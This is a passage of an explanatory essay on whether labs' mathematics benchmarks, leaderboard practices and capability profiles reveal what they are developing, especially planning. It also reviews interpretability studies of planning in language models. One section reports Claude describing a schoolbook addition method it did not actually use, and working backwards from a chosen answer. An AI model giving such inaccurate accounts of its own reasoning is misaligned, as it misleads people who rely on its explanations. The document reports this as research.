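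"Very little" still means some, and the team pushed for a couple of months to be ready for that year's contest. Outsiders can't judge how general the training was, because Brown declined to discuss the techniques. But Alexander Wei did say that the team was excited by progress on tasks that are hard to verify. A simple program can't mark a proof written in ordinary language, nor can it mark most of the work that people want from AI.

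So for this project OpenAI gave up the easy checking that makes mathematics so popular. It could have kept some of that ease by using Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Brown said Lean was useful but limited, and that the team's priority was general reasoning.

Google DeepMind had taken nearly the opposite approach to the same contest a year earlier. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, both built for mathematics, solved four of the six problems in 2024, after people had translated each problem by hand into formal mathematical language. Someone who knew only that a lab was working on Olympiad problems could not have told whether it was building a general reasoning system or one specialized for mathematics.

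OpenAI's researchers also believe that the work will carry over to other fields. The podcast's host, Sonya Huang, asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei replied that the team had aimed to develop better general techniques for reinforcement learning and was excited to use them in other domains. His claim is about the method, and it could be true even if a model trained only on mathematics improved at nothing else.

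In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, Sebastian Bubeck argues that a model that can handle proofs must be able to find and fix its own errors, because a proof requires long, consistent reasoning and a single mistake invalidates it. He expects this ability to be useful in biology and materials science, and compares this to students learning mathematics in order to think logically. Such statements are good evidence of what OpenAI's researchers expect, but measurements are needed to establish whether the skill transfers.

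None of these researchers names publicity as a reason, but it probably plays some part. An Olympiad medal is a goal that investors recognise. Huang, whose firm invests in AI companies, recalled that Sam Altman's slides already included a gold medal at the IMO when Altman pitched to the firm in 2021. Alexander Wei's announcement of OpenAI's result called it a "longstanding grand challenge in AI". *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI published the announcement right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind, whose system had also reached gold level, waited until the following Monday. The Decoder suspected that OpenAI had timed its announcement to follow MathArena's test of public models, the best of which had scored only 13 points.

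### From school problems to research

Brown told Sequoia Capital that GSM8K was still the standard test for new models in 2024, and that MATH briefly replaced it, followed by the AIME and then the USAMO. Models' scores on these tests explain why none of them lasted.

| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 20.6% (a small GPT-3 model, 2021) | 92% (GPT-4) |
| MATH | 6.9% (best model, 2021) | 94.8% (o1, 2024) |
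| AIME | 12% (GPT-4o, 2024 exams) | 95.0% (GPT-5, 2025 exams) |
| IMO 2025 | 13 of 42 points (best public model) | 35 of 42 points (OpenAI's experimental model) |
| MathArena's research problems | 17.6% (o4-mini, estimated) | 80.6% (GPT-6.1 Sol, 2026) |

OpenAI attributed one of these changes to saturation. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published when OpenAI launched o1, explained that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that these benchmarks were "no longer effective at differentiating models", so OpenAI had turned to the AIME. GSM8K's 1,000 test problems are too few to reliably separate models with similar high scores. If two models score 95% and 96%, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the difference. Some of the remaining failures may also be due to faulty problems, since Cobbe and colleagues estimated that up to 2% of the problems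 contained serious errors.

The explanation is less complete for MATH. In the same announcement, GPT-4o scored 60.3% on MATH and o1 scored 94.8%, so the benchmark could still distinguish OpenAI's own two models. The AIME left more room for o1's successors to improve, but it also made o1 look better, since o1 scored 74% to GPT-4o's 12%. Both motives probably influenced the choice.

DeepSeek moved on from the AIME as well. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that rewarding correct final answers had taken models from poor scores to saturation on the AIME and the Harvard–MIT tournament within a year. But such rewards don't penalize faulty logic, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to check. So they trained a model to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its grades to reward a model for writing proofs. The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on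 the 2024 Putnam, where the best human got 90. Here the new task did come with a new aim, rigorous reasoning. Readers know this from the researchers' explanation rather than from the change of test, which saturation would have forced anyway.

By 2026 the search for harder problems had reached research mathematics. Even MathArena's questions from new papers became too easy, so in August 2026 Dekoninck and colleagues began to favour questions that had been open until the paper appeared. These made up 25 of that month's 57 questions. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that reasoning benchmarks can no longer rely on text-only tasks that are easy to grade, take experts no more than several hours, and that experts do better than AI. New benchmarks have to give up at least one of these properties, for instance by posing problems that no human has solved.

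A hypothetical lab with a single aim since 2021, such as building a better general assistant, would have started with GSM8K because MATH was too hard to show progress. It would then have moved to MATH, the AIME, Olympiad proofs and research questions as each test became too easy for its models. An outsider who assumed that every new test meant a new project would have counted five projects instead of one.

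### How much the choice reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little the choice of mathematics can reveal. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose there is a probability of 0.30 that a certain lab is developing planning. If it is, the chance that it tests its models on mathematics is 0.9. If it isn't, the chance is still 0.7, because mathematics is easy to check, comes in known steps of difficulty and impresses people. When the lab turns out to use mathematics, the probability that it is developing planning becomes:

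(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 0.36

Among 1,000 such labs, 300 would be developing planning, and 270 of those would use mathematics problems. Of the other 700, 490 would use them too. That makes 760 labs that use mathematics problems, and the odds would still be nearly two to one that a lab picked from them at random is not developing planning.

Now suppose that the lab uses a specialised planning test, perhaps one made up of seating puzzles like the wedding problem that defeated GPT-4. Few labs would bother with it, so the chance is only 0.30 for a lab that is developing planning and 0.05 for one that isn't:

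(0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.125 = 0.72

Labs that work on planning are three times as likely to use mathematics as to use the planning test, yet the test is much better evidence that a lab works on planning. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely these labs are to use a task than labs without an interest in planning. They are 6 times as likely to use the planning test but only about 1.3 times as likely to use mathematics, which most labs would choose anyway. Even the 1.3 may be too high, because it assumes that only 70% of labs without an interest in planning use mathematics. If 85% did, learning that a lab uses mathematics would raise the probability that it works on planning only from 0.30 to 0.31.

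With the original numbers, we would learn more from a lab avoiding mathematics than from a lab using it, since the probability would fall from 0.30 to about 0.13. The same reasoning applies to choices within mathematics. Many labs would like an Olympiad medal, so trying for one reveals little about a lab's methods. But a lab interested only in mathematics would have had less reason to write its proofs in ordinary language instead of in Lean, where a computer could have checked them. OpenAI's use of ordinary language is therefore some evidence for its claim that it was pursuing general methods.

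## Do the benchmarks a lab publishes show what it is developing?

When a lab announces a new model, it usually presents the model's scores on a selection of benchmarks, called highlighted benchmarks. Almost every lab has reasons to use mathematics, so a highlighted mathematics benchmark reveals little about what the lab is developing. The other highlighted benchmarks might reveal more.

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, reviewed the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. The developers were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and four Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai). They highlighted at least one benchmark for 112 of the models, and 231 different benchmarks in total.

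Labs describe the same test in different ways, so Baack and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by what their creators say they measure. They read the paper or web page that introduced each benchmark and assigned it to one or more of 22 categories, such as mathematics, coding and strategic planning. One author did the sorting and the other two reviewed it, so the study has no measure of how often independent coders would agree. The study covers one year. Because the researchers wanted to know how labs advertise their models to the public, they excluded research papers and model cards, the technical documents in which labs often report further tests.

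### What labs highlighted in 2025

The developers had few benchmarks in common. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%.

A benchmark that only one lab highlights may reflect that lab's aims, but the lab may also have chosen it after seeing the results. Two labs with equally good models and 40 benchmarks to choose from would each lead on about 20. If each lab published only the benchmarks on which its own model led, both announcements would show a model beating its rival on every benchmark listed, and the two lists would have no benchmarks in common, although the labs could have had exactly the same aims.

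Mathematics made up 41.7% of the competencies that the 15 most popular benchmarks test, according to Baack and colleagues, ahead of reasoning and knowledge in other fields (25.0%) and coding (12.5%). That figure overstates the share of mathematics tests, because a benchmark could count in several categories. The 15 benchmarks received 24 labels, 10 of them for mathematics. Only four of those 10 benchmarks test mathematics alone: MATH, two years of the AIME, and the Harvard–MIT tournament. The others cover several subjects, and one of them, GPQA Diamond, consists of chemistry, physics and biology questions by the authors' own breakdown. The four mathematics tests still outnumber the three coding tests, but only by one.

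The labs' descriptions of the tests are not much help either. LiveCodeBench, the third most popular benchmark, was introduced as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the releases that cited it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning. xAI first listed it under coding and later under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Someone who saw a high score under "reasoning" might conclude that the lab had been working on reasoning, when the model had only solved the same programming problems as its competitors.

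Changes over time are more informative. During 2025, labs featured tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning less and less often, and featured agentic tests, in which a model uses tools and takes a series of actions to complete a task, more and more. The agentic tests were also newer:

| Category | Highlighted benchmarks | Of these, new in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic planning | 12 | 12 |
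| Using tools | 13 | 7 |
| Coding | 25 | 7 |
| Mathematics | 51 | 8 |

The first row bears on the inference from mathematics to planning. Baack and colleagues define strategic planning as finding and carrying out the intermediate steps towards a goal, which is most of what planning means. By 2025, then, labs that wanted to show that their models could plan could use tests designed for that purpose, and they began to highlight them. Highlighting these tests is better evidence of an interest in planning than a high score on the AIME.

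Saturation probably explains some of the move away from mathematics, but it doesn't explain why labs chose agentic tests over harder mathematics. The shift also continued in the labs' products. A year later, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra opened by listing computer use, web browsing and software engineering among the model's strengths, before giving the model's FrontierMath score. This suggests that the labs were working on agents. It shows much less about how any one lab differed from the others, because the trend was industry-wide.

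Baack and colleagues conclude that readers often learn less about a model's real performance from highlighted benchmarks than about the developers' "aspirations". The claim about performance is well supported. Models have so few tests in common that readers can't easily compare them, and developers don't seem to care much about a test's quality. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the exam in announcements came after this report.

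The second part is more of an interpretation, because the labs' plans weren't available to compare with the announcements. "Aspirations" could mean what a lab is trying to build, or how it would like customers and investors to see it. The word partly has the second meaning here, since the paper also calls benchmarks marketing tools. The two can differ. None of the 231 benchmarks dealt with safety or bias, which labs usually leave to their model cards, so anyone who inferred the labs' aims from the announcements alone would have concluded that no lab was working on safety.

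### Testing many versions and publishing one

A lab can also choose which version of a model to report. The best-measured case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Each model's score depends on its votes and the strength of its opponents. On this kind of scale, a model that leads another by 50 points wins about 57% of the votes between them.

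Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested many unreleased model versions on Chatbot Arena and published only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. All of Meta's appeared in March, shortly before it released Llama 4.

Picking the highest score from several versions can inflate the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on which visitors happened to vote, so the highest score is likely to have benefited from luck. The inflation is larger when the scores vary more. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above it.

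Estimates of how much a lab gains by testing several versions differ widely. Singh and colleagues report in their main text that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points in a simulation, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions. LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the effect is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and that it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. By the rule above, a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 27 points, while a gain of 11 points from 50 versions requires only about 5. So the two sides disagree mainly about how widely the scores vary.

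In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators argue that the simulation mixes up luck, which diminishes with more votes, and real differences in quality. In their view, a lab that tries 27 versions and releases the best deserves its higher score, and part of a benchmark's job is to help developers find that version. This is a fair objection to treating the 50-point figure as an estimate of luck. It answers the worry about fairness less well, because a competitor that submits one version gets no such help.

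Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly point out that the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. The gap is therefore what one would expect from luck, which is the effect the experiment was meant to demonstrate. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Two pairs are too few to show how much a lab with 27 versions would gain.

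The sides also disagree about access to private testing, which Singh and colleagues describe as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. LMArena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for, and that large labs submit more because they build more. It promised to state this explicitly in future and, if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first replies didn't address the main point, that a company could try dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

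Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena was defending its own leaderboard, and several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on it. The authors acknowledge this and say they began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer votes than larger companies' models did.

Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's benchmark results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. Such a table of scores does not describe any model that anyone can use. A reader who compared the mathematics and coding scores to see what Meta had focused on would be comparing two different systems.

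Selective reporting distorts what benchmarks show about a lab's abilities more than what they show about its aims. Meta submitted 27 versions to a chatbot leaderboard in one month, so it evidently wanted people to prefer its chatbot. The number of submissions is stronger evidence of Meta's priorities than the score it published, but outsiders know about it only because Singh and colleagues investigated.

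### Tests that labs make or pay for

Making a benchmark takes a lab more time and money than running someone else's, so the benchmarks a lab makes should be a better guide to its aims. Baack and colleagues found 36 highlighted benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and used on its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 that it had created. The practice seems to be growing, as 19 of the 36 came out in 2025.

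Results on such tests can influence what a lab does next. *More than Marketing?* (2024) interviewed people who use benchmarks in their work and found that they used the results to decide whether to change a model or continue developing it. In some cases, a bad result ended work on a model for good. Making a test takes work, so a lab that makes its own probably intends to use it for such decisions.

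A lab may publish a benchmark because it is working on the skill being tested, or to show off something its model already does well. The scores at the time of publication help readers tell which. When OpenAI published GSM8K in 2021, its own models did badly on it, so the test did little to promote them. If a lab introduces a test together with a new model that does very well on it, readers can't easily tell whether the lab had been working towards the test for a year or had written it the month before.

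### Who paid for FrontierMath

It is useful to know who is behind a benchmark, but outsiders may find out late. OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and contributed technical expertise, but Epoch AI mentioned neither when it launched the benchmark in November 2024.

The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly disclosing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that Epoch AI asked for permission before the launch, but received it only ahead of the announcement of OpenAI's o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, and used the comparison in its marketing, as The Decoder reported. Epoch AI then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but still didn't explain that OpenAI owned the problems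 and had most of the solutions.

This became public in January 2025, after someone who had worked on the project for Epoch AI complained in an online forum that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had been kept in the dark. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI then set out the terms:

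- Epoch AI holds back the solutions to a set of 50 problems, so that it can test models independently.
- Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
- Epoch AI was free to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Many of them didn't know, and Epoch AI accepts that it should have told them more systematically.

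Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Outsiders cannot check this promise, and even if OpenAI kept it, the problems could have influenced o3. A lab might train ten versions of a model, test them all on FrontierMath and keep the one that scores best. The problems would then have helped to shape the model without entering its training data. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this.

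The set of 50 problems was meant to settle such doubts, but Epoch AI was still finalising it in January, so it could not have been used to check o3's score in December. Epoch AI also had no part in OpenAI's test of o3. Its own later results differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists some innocent explanations. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let it compute for longer, and it tested o3 on 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

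People objected mainly because they had thought FrontierMath was an independent test that no lab could see. But the commission is better evidence of OpenAI's aims than the score is. OpenAI paid for hundreds of problems that existing models almost always failed, which suggests that it expected to make progress on hard mathematics and wanted to measure it. It then commissioned even harder problems. An outsider who knew about the contract in November 2024 could have guessed that OpenAI's next model would be much better at mathematics, but not how general its abilities would be.

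Epoch AI now states next to the FrontierMath scores that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Readers can take this into account when OpenAI features a FrontierMath result, as it did in the opening lines of its GPT-6 Astra announcement.

### What a model is unusually good at

One can look for a lab's priorities in its models' capability profiles, without relying on what the lab chooses to publish. A capability profile is the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses across domains, relative to its overall level. If a lab's models are consistently better at software engineering than their overall level predicts, the lab may have put more work into that area.

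Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports such a profile for Anthropic's Claude models. It builds on Epoch AI's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains the method. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three quantities:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The calculation has three steps:

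1. Use the results of all models on all benchmarks to estimate C for every model, and D and α for every benchmark.
2. Keep the benchmarks' D and α fixed and look only at the mathematics benchmarks. For each model, find the value of C that best fits its scores on them. This is its mathematics index.
3. Compare this with the model's overall index.

For a mathematics benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.1 (invented numbers), the formula predicts a score of 62% for a model with an overall index of 155. If the model instead scores 73%, the score predicted for an index of 160, its mathematics index is five points above its overall index.

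Epoch AI found that most generations of Claude did better on software engineering than their overall index predicted, and worse on mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had roughly the opposite profile in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI in math* gives it a record mathematics index of 170, an overall index of 166 and a software index of 164. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an overall index of 164 and a software index of 167.

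An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found the same pattern without first sorting the benchmarks into domains. It used principal component analysis, which looks for the few underlying patterns that account for most of the variation in a table of numbers. The largest pattern, which explained about half the variation, was that models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. The second was being good at agentic tasks but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five models that fitted it best were all versions of Claude. The second pattern was only borderline statistically significant.

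Epoch AI thinks Anthropic seems to be giving Claude this profile on purpose, because it matches what people generally take to be the company's priorities. This is plausible, since Anthropic has concentrated on models that can write software as agents, and a company that puts its training data and computing power into one kind of task should get better results on it. Epoch AI treats the pattern as a little evidence that labs have to work on different abilities separately. If all abilities improved together whatever a lab worked on, its priorities would not show in its models' profiles.

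Still, the same profile can have other causes. The index compares models with one another, so a low mathematics index may reflect competitors' work more than the lab's own. If OpenAI and Google put great effort into mathematics while Anthropic gave every domain equal attention, Claude would look weak at mathematics and strong elsewhere. Epoch AI also requires only two benchmarks in a domain, so one that happens to suit a particular model will raise that model's index for the domain.

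A profile of a model's results can also be misleading about a lab's priorities, because the lab may be working hardest on what its models do worst. For example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the best model for software engineering to date" in its announcement, although Epoch AI's software index placed Fable 5.1 three points higher. OpenAI may have had other tests in mind, but it clearly cared about software engineering. Someone who looked only at the model's profile could have concluded that mathematics was the priority and software engineering an afterthought.

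Changes in a profile can suggest where a lab has recently made an effort, but they can also have other causes. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that Claude's gap in mathematics might be closing, since the mathematics indexes of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their overall indexes. Soon afterwards, Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, ahead of about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026. Anthropic may have decided to work on mathematics, or better general training may have improved mathematics along with other skills. Someone who had inferred from the older profile that Anthropic wasn't interested in mathematics would probably not have predicted this result.

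## Does solving mathematics problems show that a model plans?

Inferring planning from a mathematics score assumes that solving the problems requires planning. The problem about Mrs. Lim's milk didn't require it, and neither does this longer one from Understanding AI: John gives Susan five apples and then six more. Susan eats three, gives three to Charlie and gives the rest to Bob, who eats one and gives Charlie half of what remains. John gives Charlie seven apples, Charlie gives Susan two-thirds of his, and Susan gives four back. How many apples does Charlie have now?

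A solver can keep a tally for each person and update it after every sentence. Susan has 11 apples, then 8, then 5, and Charlie has 3. Bob takes Susan's 5, eats one and gives two to Charlie, who then has 5. John's seven bring Charlie to 12, Charlie gives away 8 and keeps 4, and Susan's four bring Charlie to 8. The problem is long, and one mistake makes the answer wrong, but the solver never has to look beyond the next sentence.

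The wedding problem that GPT-4 failed to solve is hard because it requires looking ahead. There are 1,401,400 ways to divide the 15 guests into threes, and 17 pairs refuse to sit together. GPT-4 put Alice with Chuck and Donald, and Bethany with Fiona and Ellen. That left three tables for nine guests, including Henry, Louise and Margaret, who all refuse to sit with one another, so each remaining table had to take one of them. GPT-4 instead filled the next table with Jason, Grant and Ingrid, which made the puzzle impossible because only two tables were left for those three.

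That table also broke a rule, which Timothy Lee overlooked, since Grant had refused to sit with Ingrid. But GPT-4 didn't get stuck because of the broken rule. A table of Jason, Grant and Kimmie would have broken no rule, and it too would have made it impossible to seat the remaining guests. GPT-4 could have kept its first two tables and seated Henry with Grant and Jason, Louise with Ingrid and Nancy, and Margaret with Olivia and Kimmie. To find this arrangement, a solver must either undo the third table and try again, or notice in advance that Henry, Louise and Margaret each need a separate table.

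Most mathematics problems fall somewhere between the apples problem and the wedding seating problem. In the AIME problem about the rotated parabola, a poor choice of method leads to a long calculation with more chances for error, but an equation that follows from the problem stays true whatever the solver writes next. In the wedding problem, a badly filled table uses up seats that other guests need. Some mathematics problems work like the wedding problem, such as those that ask for a grid of numbers satisfying several conditions at once. By contrast, *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) places GSM8K among the tests that involve only shallow reasoning and give no insight into planning.

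### Working out what the answer needs

A word problem can still call for a modest kind of planning if it contains facts that the answer doesn't need. For example, suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question is "What is Y?" A solver that computes every value will calculate E unnecessarily, but it can avoid this by working back from Y, which depends only on X.

This example comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which looked for such planning in very small models. The researchers wrote a program that generates school-style problems about, say, the number of backpacks in each classroom of each school. The program draws up a network of quantities that depend on one another, describes each in one sentence and shuffles the sentences so their order doesn't help. The arithmetic is easy because numbers wrap round at 23, like hours on a clock. The harder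 problems have at least 90 trillion different solution patterns, far too many for a model of about 100 million parameters to memorise.

The models trained only on these problems. They solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and about 80% of the hardest ones, which took up to 32 operations. The longest training problems took 21. The models' solutions almost never included an unnecessary calculation.

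Ye and colleagues used probes to find out when a model computed which quantities the answer depended on. A probe is a simple program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers passing through a model. They stopped the model after it had read the question but before it wrote any of the solution, named one of the quantities, and had the probe predict whether the answer depended on it. On the harder set, the probe was right 99.6% of the time for the longest problems seen in training and 95.5% for those with 32 operations. Probes on an untrained model did much worse, so the information came from the trained model, not the probe.

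The models' errors are further evidence of this. When Ye and colleagues changed the question at the end of a problem, the models sometimes calculated a quantity they didn't need. In half to five-sixths of these cases, the probe had marked that quantity as needed before the model began its solution.

This is good evidence that a language model can learn from mathematics alone to work out what it needs before it starts. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The models trained on huge numbers of worked solutions with no unnecessary steps, which is close to being taught the skill directly. Ye and colleagues do not claim that the result applies to GPT-4 or to harder mathematics. The problems also test only part of planning, because unnecessary calculations do no harm and so the solver never has to undo anything.

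Larger models trained on ordinary text seem to plan less far ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed the open model Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the test tasks. The 12 tasks included GSM8K, MATH and the AIME, all converted to multiple choice. The probes had to predict three things from the model's internal activity as it wrote: the next eight tokens, the length of the whole chain of thought and the final answer.

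One task was to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when its accuracy jumped to well over 90%. The smaller model's probe had the right upcoming token among its top five guesses more than half the time, but only for the next two tokens. The probes mostly failed to predict the length of the reasoning, except where it followed from the length of the question.

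The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The absence of an early answer is weak evidence against a plan, because someone about to add up a column of figures knows every step in advance but not the total. The failure to predict length is stronger evidence, because a solver with a complete plan should have some idea of how long it will take. But Xu and colleagues did not test for information about the quantities a problem needs, which is what Ye and colleagues had found.

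*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similarly short horizon when models generate random samples. Signs of planning faded quickly with distance but grew stronger as the model's own text accumulated. This suggests that large models do much of their planning in what they write. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) supports that view. In its experiment, a reasoning model could briefly take over from an ordinary one in the middle of a solution. Tokens that mark planning made up 1.9% of the ordinary model's text but 33.3% of the tokens at which the reasoning model took over. The reasoning model mostly left routine arithmetic to the ordinary model, which could calculate but often needed help deciding what to calculate.

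### Planning a rhyme

A probe shows that a model contains some information, but not that the model uses it. A model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on has no plan, although a probe could predict its next dozen tokens from its internal activity. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives this example and argues that researchers have to change the internal activity and see whether the output changes.

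Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, where they work. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. The researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They built a stand-in for the model, with 30 million "features" in place of neurons. Each feature is rarely active, and it often corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as Texas.
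2. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output.
3. They returned to the real model, suppressed or boosted the features in question, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

In one case, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When "rabbit" was suppressed, the model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it changed the words before the rhyme to fit. When the features for "rabbit" or "green" were boosted in 25 other poems, the next line ended with the boosted word 70% of the time. This is strong evidence of planning on a small scale, since the model selects an ending and then words that lead to it.

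The same method shows something quite different for the sum 36 + 59. The model used two pathways at once. One estimated the size of the total, at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, through something like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. (Other models may add differently: Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how the open model Llama 3.1 8B places numbers on circles, rather as one might picture the months of the year.)

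When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, saying that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers found a different method inside the model. A written plan can be just as unreliable a guide to how a model reaches its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that written reasoning helps by carrying intermediate results from one step of the computation to the next, even though the English text does not faithfully explain the process.

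Planning ahead can make a model's working less trustworthy. A comment under *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, compares the rhymes with a mathematics example in which Claude decided what number a calculation should end with and then found steps to get there. Working backwards from a chosen answer is a kind of planning, but it does not solve the problem.

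Lindsey and colleagues report that they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, and that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They present their cases to show that such mechanisms exist, not to measure how common they are. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, so several researchers have since looked for the same mechanisms in open models.

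Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" to fit a noun it hasn't written yet. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When the models wrote couplets, the researchers could make the larger ones end on a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words had. They conclude that these models seldom plan more than a few words ahead.

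Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, are more optimistic. They used a simpler method on 23 open models. They measured the average difference between a model's activity on, say, lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", then added that difference to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme in the next line even in models with a billion parameters. They also deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. The model's word matched the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading up to that rhyme. The effect was weaker in small models, so the two teams disagree mainly about where to set the threshold for planning.

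*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) at first seemed to reproduce Anthropic's finding in two small models. In the clearest example, an intervention raised the probability of "around" from almost nothing to 46%, but only at the last position before the model wrote its answer. A correction in July 2026 added that intervening at the line break, where Claude had seemed to plan, had no effect in these models.

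All of this evidence concerns planning single words a few places ahead, and planning a proof requires much more. It also gives a reason not to generalise from one task to another. In one model that Maar and colleagues examined closely, the parts that carried a planned rhyme contributed little to planning an answer. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks where planning helps most in training. If they are right, a model could plan when solving word problems and still be unable to plan a delivery route.

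### Moving blocks

The more direct approach is to give models planning tasks. *PlanBench* comes from the group of Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University. Its best-known tasks use Blocksworld, an old puzzle in AI research in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, and can put the block down on the table or on another uncovered block. The model reads these rules, a starting arrangement and a goal, and has to list the moves. A program then checks that every move is legal and that the last one reaches the goal, so the model is graded on the whole plan and not just on a final number.

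In one example, a red block stands on a blue one and a yellow block on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 put yellow on the table, then red on the table, then orange on red. The plan works, but moving red was unnecessary. It passes *PlanBench*'s plan generation test but would fail a separate test that requires the most efficient plan. *PlanBench* has six other tests, including one in which the model has to revise its plan after an unexpected event.

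Valmeekam and colleagues also wrote disguised versions of the puzzles, which replace the names of the actions and relations with misleading words or random strings. The structure of each puzzle stays the same, so a program that uses only that structure does equally well, but a model that relies on familiar text about stacking blocks will do worse.

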